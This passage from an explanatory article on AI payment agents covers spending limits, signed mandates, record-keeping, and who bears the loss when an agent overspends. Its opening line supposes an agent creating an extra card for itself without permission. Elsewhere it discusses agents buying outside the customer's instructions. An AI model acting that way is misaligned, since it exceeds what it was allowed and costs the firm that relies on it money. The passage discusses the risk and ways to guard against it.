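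An agent that created an extra card for itself without permission would raise a similar problem. The firm should have a person check the statements, and it shouldn't let the same agent both review and pay them.

### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A limit held by the bank or issuer | The most the firm allowed, and whether the provider approved a payment above it | Whether the firm wanted the purchase |
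| A signed mandate | Which goods, sellers and prices the buyer approved | Whether the buyer understood the mandate, and what the seller delivered |
| A reconciled account | What the merchant charged, which receipts match, and when the firm noticed a problem | What the firm had told the agent to buy |

The firm should save dated copies of its limits, because the current setting doesn't prove what the limit was on an earlier date. Goodwin advises agent providers to record what the customer reviewed and approved, when, and under what conditions, and warns that a ticked box isn't enough. Visa already requires registered agent providers to verify the customer's instructions and keep records of them.

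A mandate can also help the merchant. In the earlier case of the $50 camera, the merchant could use the buyer's signature on the mandate to defend the $80 charge. A saved copy of the original request would give the buyer some evidence against the agent's provider.

### Who gains from a tight limit

A firm benefits most from a spending limit when its own agent makes a mistake, because the firm usually bears that loss. If the agent overspends on a business credit card, a $1,000 limit saves the firm up to $49,000. If a thief spends the same amount, the firm owes at most $50, so the limit mainly protects the issuer and the merchants.

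The issuer has good reason to detect thieves but less reason to prevent an agent's mistakes, because it can usually bill the firm for them. It bears that loss mainly when the firm can't pay or the contract makes the issuer responsible. The issuer also earns fees on purchases, so a tight limit costs it some revenue.

American Express's pledge would make the issuer pay for some of the agent's errors. *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports that the company expects agents to improve and customers' confidence to bring it more business. Until agents improve, the company would have a direct financial reason to refuse purchases that break the customer's instructions.

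Agent providers have the least certain incentives, because the law doesn't yet settle when they must compensate a user. A firm that uses an agent can reduce that uncertainty by negotiating a contract that makes the provider pay for purchases outside the signed conditions. Large merchants can also shift some of their risk to agent providers by contract, but Goodwin doubts that smaller ones have the bargaining power. A small firm that uses an agent may also lack that power, and would then need to set the limit itself.
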